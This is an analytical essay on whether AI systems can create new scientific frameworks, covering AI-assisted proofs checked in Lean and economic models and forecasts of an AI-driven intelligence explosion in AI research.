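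Some mathematicians also thought the Jacobian result taught them little. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said it mainly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". He compared it to a tablet from heaven with the message that cancer can be cured but no explanation of how. The conjecture mattered because people hoped a proof would reveal something about the structure of the polynomial maps it concerns, and a lone counterexample reveals much less. Mathew said that one can check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

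The later results are harder to dismiss in this way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other. Stepanov's method and Alpöge's description of his starting point as a combination of two quite different ideas both make a new connection more likely. But Alpöge also says that one of those ideas was new, and nobody yet knows how much of the remaining argument is new.

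Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the October manuscripts began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's move 37. Neither judgment is evidence of a new framework. Move 37 was original but, as Thomas Wolf pointed out, it followed the existing rules. The comparison supports the claim that machines can have ideas that surprise experts, but leaves open whether they can change the concepts experts use.

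Alpöge thinks most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy", and that any real difficulty shows that mathematicians' current setup is "just dumb at the moment". On that view, the conceptual advance would be a better setup that makes the proof short, and the 17 million lines show only that the current setup was barely good enough to produce a proof.

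Machines may also be improving at choosing questions. In July Buzzard said that the questions they ask are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". Three months later, several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, had posed the questions answered in OpenAI's manuscripts, since some were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model can at least find questions that experts consider surprising. A conceptual revolution would also require questions that cannot be expressed in the old concepts.

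### What a proof checker can't settle

Lean depends on a small program called a kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A bug in the kernel could make it accept an invalid proof. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

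The kernel can't check whether the statement at the top of a file has the meaning its author claims. A file called "Riemann hypothesis" could contain a valid proof of a slightly easier statement. The organisations that certified Alpöge's proof therefore used two independent tools to compare his statement with the version in the standard library.

A formal check certifies old proofs as readily as new ones, so novelty needs a different check. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. That is useful work, even though the proofs weren't new.

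In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that outsiders can't properly test most claims of AI discovery because they can't search the training data for an earlier solution, seldom see the prompts, and don't hear about the failures. If a company tried 4,000 problems and announced only its ten best results, readers would learn what the model can sometimes do but not how often it succeeds. In October, OpenAI partly addressed this objection by publishing the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It did not publish the prompts, and Sutherland wants it to also list the problems the model failed to solve.

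These gaps matter more for frameworks than for results. A correct proof is useful no matter who thought of it, but judging whether a machine can form a new concept requires knowing which concepts people gave it. The parties in the Navier–Stokes and enzyme cases disagree about which concepts those were.

### Open-ended research

Most research does not produce a statement that a computer can check. In July 2026 Kirgis and co-authors published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

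The experiment covered only two cases, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine's answer differs from their own. Still, the result contrasts sharply with those in mathematics. The model could write and run all the necessary code but failed to judge which findings were worth having, an ability that Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks. Stronger models had appeared by September, so the experiment is better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how long it will last.

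AI may also influence which questions people ask. In a 2026 study in *Nature* of about 41 million papers, Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics they studied as a group was about 5 percent narrower. One likely reason is that AI works best on topics with plenty of data, so its users concentrate on those. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing, and nearly all the papers predate the models of 2026. The narrowing is also small, though it could matter if the missing topics are the ones where new concepts would have arisen.

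Li and colleagues suggest why AI might favour combining ideas over replacing them. A scientist with a large memory can combine more ideas, but replacing an old idea with a more elegant one may require forgetting part of what one knows. Language models are trained on a vast range of text and do not easily forget it. This explanation fits the unit-distance result well, but it is a conjecture about minds in general, and Li and colleagues did not measure the use of AI.

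Jimenez and colleagues worry that groups who consult the same few models will start to use the same methods, especially if AI also helps judge grants and papers, because a model may favor proposals that resemble past ones. They think machines excel at exploring possibilities already latent in existing knowledge, while people create new spaces of possibility, as Newton, Maxwell and Einstein did. But these three examples don't show that a machine couldn't do the same.

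### No new framework so far

AI systems have settled some of the hardest problems in mathematics without producing a new framework. This may be only weak evidence that they can't produce one, because new frameworks are rare. Suppose a science gets a new framework once every 25 years and AI would make this ten times as frequent. The expected number in a single year is then 0.4, and the chance of seeing none is 67 percent. Someone who began the year thinking there was a 50 percent chance that AI can produce frameworks at that rate should end it at about 40 percent. If AI were speeding up ten such sciences equally, the chance of seeing none in any of them would be only 2 percent, and the lack of new frameworks would be strong evidence. But few sciences have used AI in the way mathematics did in 2026.

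Confident statements about what AI can't do had also soon become outdated. In July Buzzard said that models could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof because they tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. Seven weeks later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. In August Anthropic published Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a successful attempt followed in November. One week before the November announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to an Eliezer Yudkowsky post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

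New frameworks can also go unrecognised for a long time. In 1831 the French mathematician Évariste Galois submitted a paper on which polynomial equations a formula can solve. The referee could not follow it. Galois died the next year, Joseph Liouville published the work in 1846, and only around 1870 did mathematicians treat its central concept, the group, as a subject in its own right. An observer in 1831 would have judged the paper an obscure new result about equations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH) could likewise contain a concept that nobody has yet drawn out of it, and Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote after the announcement that "now the work on RH can begin".

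Machines could shorten this delay, since a team had cut the proof to less than 0.5% of its original length within days. But a shorter proof is not necessarily more illuminating, and Lean can confirm only that it is still valid.

The speed of progress in mathematics is also weaker evidence about conceptual frameworks than about results. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". But nobody could have set up such a test for general relativity in 1907, because stating what to test for required concepts that Einstein had not yet developed.

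## What the views imply for forecasts of AI progress

Much AI research produces programs that a computer can score, and automatic scoring also let machines advance quickly in mathematics. Many forecasters therefore expect AI systems to take over AI research, with each generation building a better one sooner than people could. The mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

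His premises don't justify the word "unquestionably." Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none exceeds 120. An explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink too fast.

I. J. Good believed that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could build the first ultraintelligent machine. His argument therefore starts with a conceptual advance by humans. Forecasters who expect larger versions of present systems to start the intelligence explosion leave out that step.

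David Chalmers, one of BACON's critics, later formulated the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as intelligent as the first. Thorstad (2024) quotes and disputes the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

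### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Ed Felten doubted that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. In 2018, on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, he pointed to computer chess. Computing power and the quality of chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the programs' Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, had risen almost linearly.

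If designing machines is like playing chess, the speed of improvement might grow only with the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt = k · log I

Here I is the machine's intelligence and k is a constant. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 1,000. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T log T, so going from T = 100 to T = 1,000 would multiply it by 15, while linear growth would multiply it by 10. Felten found this model plausible from his study of how much computation different problems need, though he didn't claim to know that machine design works this way. He put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

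One answer is that the straight line depends on the scale. Equal steps in Elo multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. The same chess programs therefore improved exponentially if one measures them by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows which of these scales research ability resembles.

The other answer is that a company's workforce of AI researchers could grow exponentially even if each one's ability rose as slowly as an Elo rating. If the company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Felten's equation leaves out this growth in numbers, which most recent models of an explosion depend on.

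### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes how fast their intelligence is predicted to grow. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often flattens out. World population once followed a similar curve, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

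Thorstad doesn't think Chalmers has supplied the evidence. Chalmers noted that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment early in computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Turing also had contemporaries who were more intelligent but designed no computers, so the example shows a difference in design ability and is little evidence about intelligence. Thorstad replies similarly to Bostrom's suggestions. For instance, a company could improve a machine by training it on the whole Library of Congress, but only once.

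Thorstad's positive case includes the rising cost of ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits and the weak link between hardware and intelligence. Drug research illustrates the rising cost. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chips illustrate the weak link between hardware and intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

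These objections work well against growth through many orders of magnitude, but less well against a shorter burst. Thorstad admits that falling research productivity may not matter much for a process that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and a few years' progress in a few months would still be an enormous event. Falling productivity also doesn't rule out acceleration, because the number of researchers may rise faster than the problems get harder. Whether it does is a quantitative question, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats it as one by recasting Good's argument as one about the growth rate of reinvested thinking.

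### When the loop feeds itself

The idea production function makes the growth rate of knowledge A equal to α · S^λ · A^(−β), where S is research effort. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so S rises in proportion to A. With that substitution (and a new constant, α′),

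growth rate of A = α′ · A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. The ratio r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort when the growth rate is constant. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds more than enough research effort for efficiency to double again at the same rate.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, that factor is about 0.76 when r is 1.4 and 1.23 when r is 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

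| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 78 months | 30 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 9.1 months | 1 month | 3.9 years |

With r = 1.4, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about 50 months. This is physically impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, but it can't be used to predict when.

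Bloom and colleagues' estimates, discussed earlier, imply that r, the returns to research, is 5 for chips and 0.29 for the whole economy if λ is 1. Moore's law is Thorstad's main example of ideas getting harder to find, yet the r for chips is well above the threshold for an explosion. No explosion followed because transistors don't design chips, and the returns to research matter for an explosion only if the product can do the research.

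Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues' work on the chess program Stockfish gives about 0.8. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges extended below 1, but much of the probability lay above it. They warn that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled a software explosion in 2025 using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

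Nobody can narrow this down because estimates of algorithmic progress vary too much. If progress has been steady, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. Keeping its figure for effort but letting efficiency improve 2.5-fold a year gives 0.83, and letting it improve tenfold gives 2.1. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include all three rates.

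### Whether experiments need more chips

The argument so far measures research effort only by the number of researchers. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a million tireless programmers might spend their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, with the rest going to experiments and other work that never reached a product.

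Suppose AI multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 while the chips for experiments stay fixed. If every experiment needs a set amount of both, research effort doesn't rise at all. If researchers and chips can partly replace each other, and researchers have a weight of one-third, effort rises by the cube root of 1,000, or tenfold. The one-third matches one estimate of researchers' pay as a share of the cost of developing leading models. That weight would also cut the strength of the loop to a third, so a field with an r of 1.4 would behave as if it had an r of 0.47, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

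People who expect an explosion answer that researchers with plenty of time and few chips could plan each experiment more carefully, stop failing runs early and test ideas on small models. But small tests can mislead. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, was modest with little compute but enormous with a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once algorithmic progress gets ahead of the compute available for training. They also give a reason to doubt this case: developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale only because they expected to have ever more compute.

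Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips by looking at how companies responded when the relative price of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive. Companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips, which would ease the bottleneck, though building data centres takes longer than writing software.

Even without a shortage of chips, researchers can get in one another's way. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity after machines have automated research. In the formula, these limits correspond to a λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers achieve only about 32 times as much per month, and r is half what it would otherwise be.

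### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
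- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude in April 2026, Claude's were better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

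These are all measures of the work going into research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI doing a growing share of research does not show that the process is self-sustaining, because each cycle must also make the next one more productive. If models take over the easiest quarter of the work, their share rises quickly, but the hardest part still determines how fast research advances.

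Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made this point in September in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* He interpreted OpenAI's results on tasks from its real research as flat. Epoch AI's general capability index also shows no obvious explosion. It has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Steady progress counts against a strong loop, since the companies were rapidly adding staff and chips throughout. It doesn't rule out a weak loop, which might have kept the index rising when progress would otherwise have slowed.

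Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the loop is. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They assume that r, the return to research, is 1. From past models, they estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15 percent per point.

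One estimate of how much each point adds comes from comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When the older one came out in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers at all. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point added about 9 percent. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48 percent instead of 100 percent, so the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs.

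The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and faster engineers don't speed up the experiments. If the true figure is twofold, each point adds only 4 percent. But the gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the required gain falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't sustaining itself yet but appears to be getting stronger. The calculation supports the claim that the loop is getting stronger better than the claim that it isn't yet sustaining itself.

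### Whether the loop needs a revolution

Nearly all the work covered by these measurements is normal science. The agents write code, tune training runs and look for changes that raise a known score. This kind of loop could speed up AI research considerably without new concepts, as long as the present framework leaves room for improvement.

Suppose that present methods can become about 1,000 times more efficient, which is ten doublings, and that further progress then needs a new framework for learning. If people tripled efficiency every year, they would get there in about 6.3 years. With r = 1.4, a self-sustaining loop starting at the same speed would get there in about 2.4 years. Progress would then stop until someone found the new framework. Whether people called the faster progress an explosion would depend mostly on what the improved systems could do.

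Some parts of the work may run out of room for improvement sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect one can only double the speed. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little computation, as in making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new architectures, where a fair test takes a lot. This could produce a burst of growth that ends once the parts AI can't improve account for most of the cost.

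They also separate narrow abilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A loop needs only the narrow kind, so it could run fast inside the laboratories and still produce little progress on research taste or on the ability to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. Ilya Sutskever thinks present models lack that ability to learn. People who believe new concepts lie outside the search will expect the loop to stall there.

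AI progress might not stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying to improve a benchmark score could come across an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Testing an idea on the scale of the transformer takes few enough resources that an automated laboratory could plausibly find another one. A new framework would be harder to find this way if, like Copernicus's system, it at first performed no better than the one it replaced.

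### How each view moves a date

People who see discovery as search have the most reason to extrapolate from current trends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The testing organisation METR found that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. In April 2026 the project estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would reach about 2,000 hours, a working year, in the autumn of 2028, or in the spring of 2030 if it doubled every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025.

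METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the starting point is uncertain. The extrapolation also assumes that a year's work differs from a day's work only in length. That may be true of much programming, but a year of research often includes discovering that the original question was a bad one. A sceptic about machine concepts will doubt that success on many short tasks predicts success at making such discoveries.

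The sceptic's forecast should cover a wide range of dates, rather than add ten years to everyone else's, because a missing idea could arrive next month or in 50 years. Suppose a forecaster gives present methods a 40 percent chance of producing an automated researcher by 2030. Otherwise the field needs a new idea, which has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year and takes three more years to develop. The median date is then about 2033, but there is a 20 percent chance that the automated researcher arrives after 2050. Another forecaster could share that median and disagree widely about the later dates.

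Shrinking gains affect the forecast through r. In the table of doubling times, ten doublings take 3.9 years if r is 1.4 and 30 years if it is 0.7, and both values are consistent with the published estimates. Experts and superforecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 thought a marked speed-up was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was much more confident in May 2026, giving a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

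The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates for a harder achievement. In a survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could run an AI laboratory in 2029 but performed poorly as a barrister would not qualify, so Clark and the panel could both be right. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

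If progress is limited by how fast evidence can be gathered, the forecast dates for AI research hardly change, because most of its experiments run on computers, but the dates for other fields become much later. An automated laboratory could produce excellent ideas about ageing in 2029 and still lack results from mice and patients in 2040, because of the limiting factors Amodei lists.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change, because they think that companies and governments will take decades to reorganise their work around AI, and that people are already near the limit of how well human affairs can be predicted. They can point to a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only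 1.4 percent over the next three. The survey is good evidence that adoption lags behind AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence about AI laboratories, which have fewer habits to change and were using AI for their own work before anyone else.
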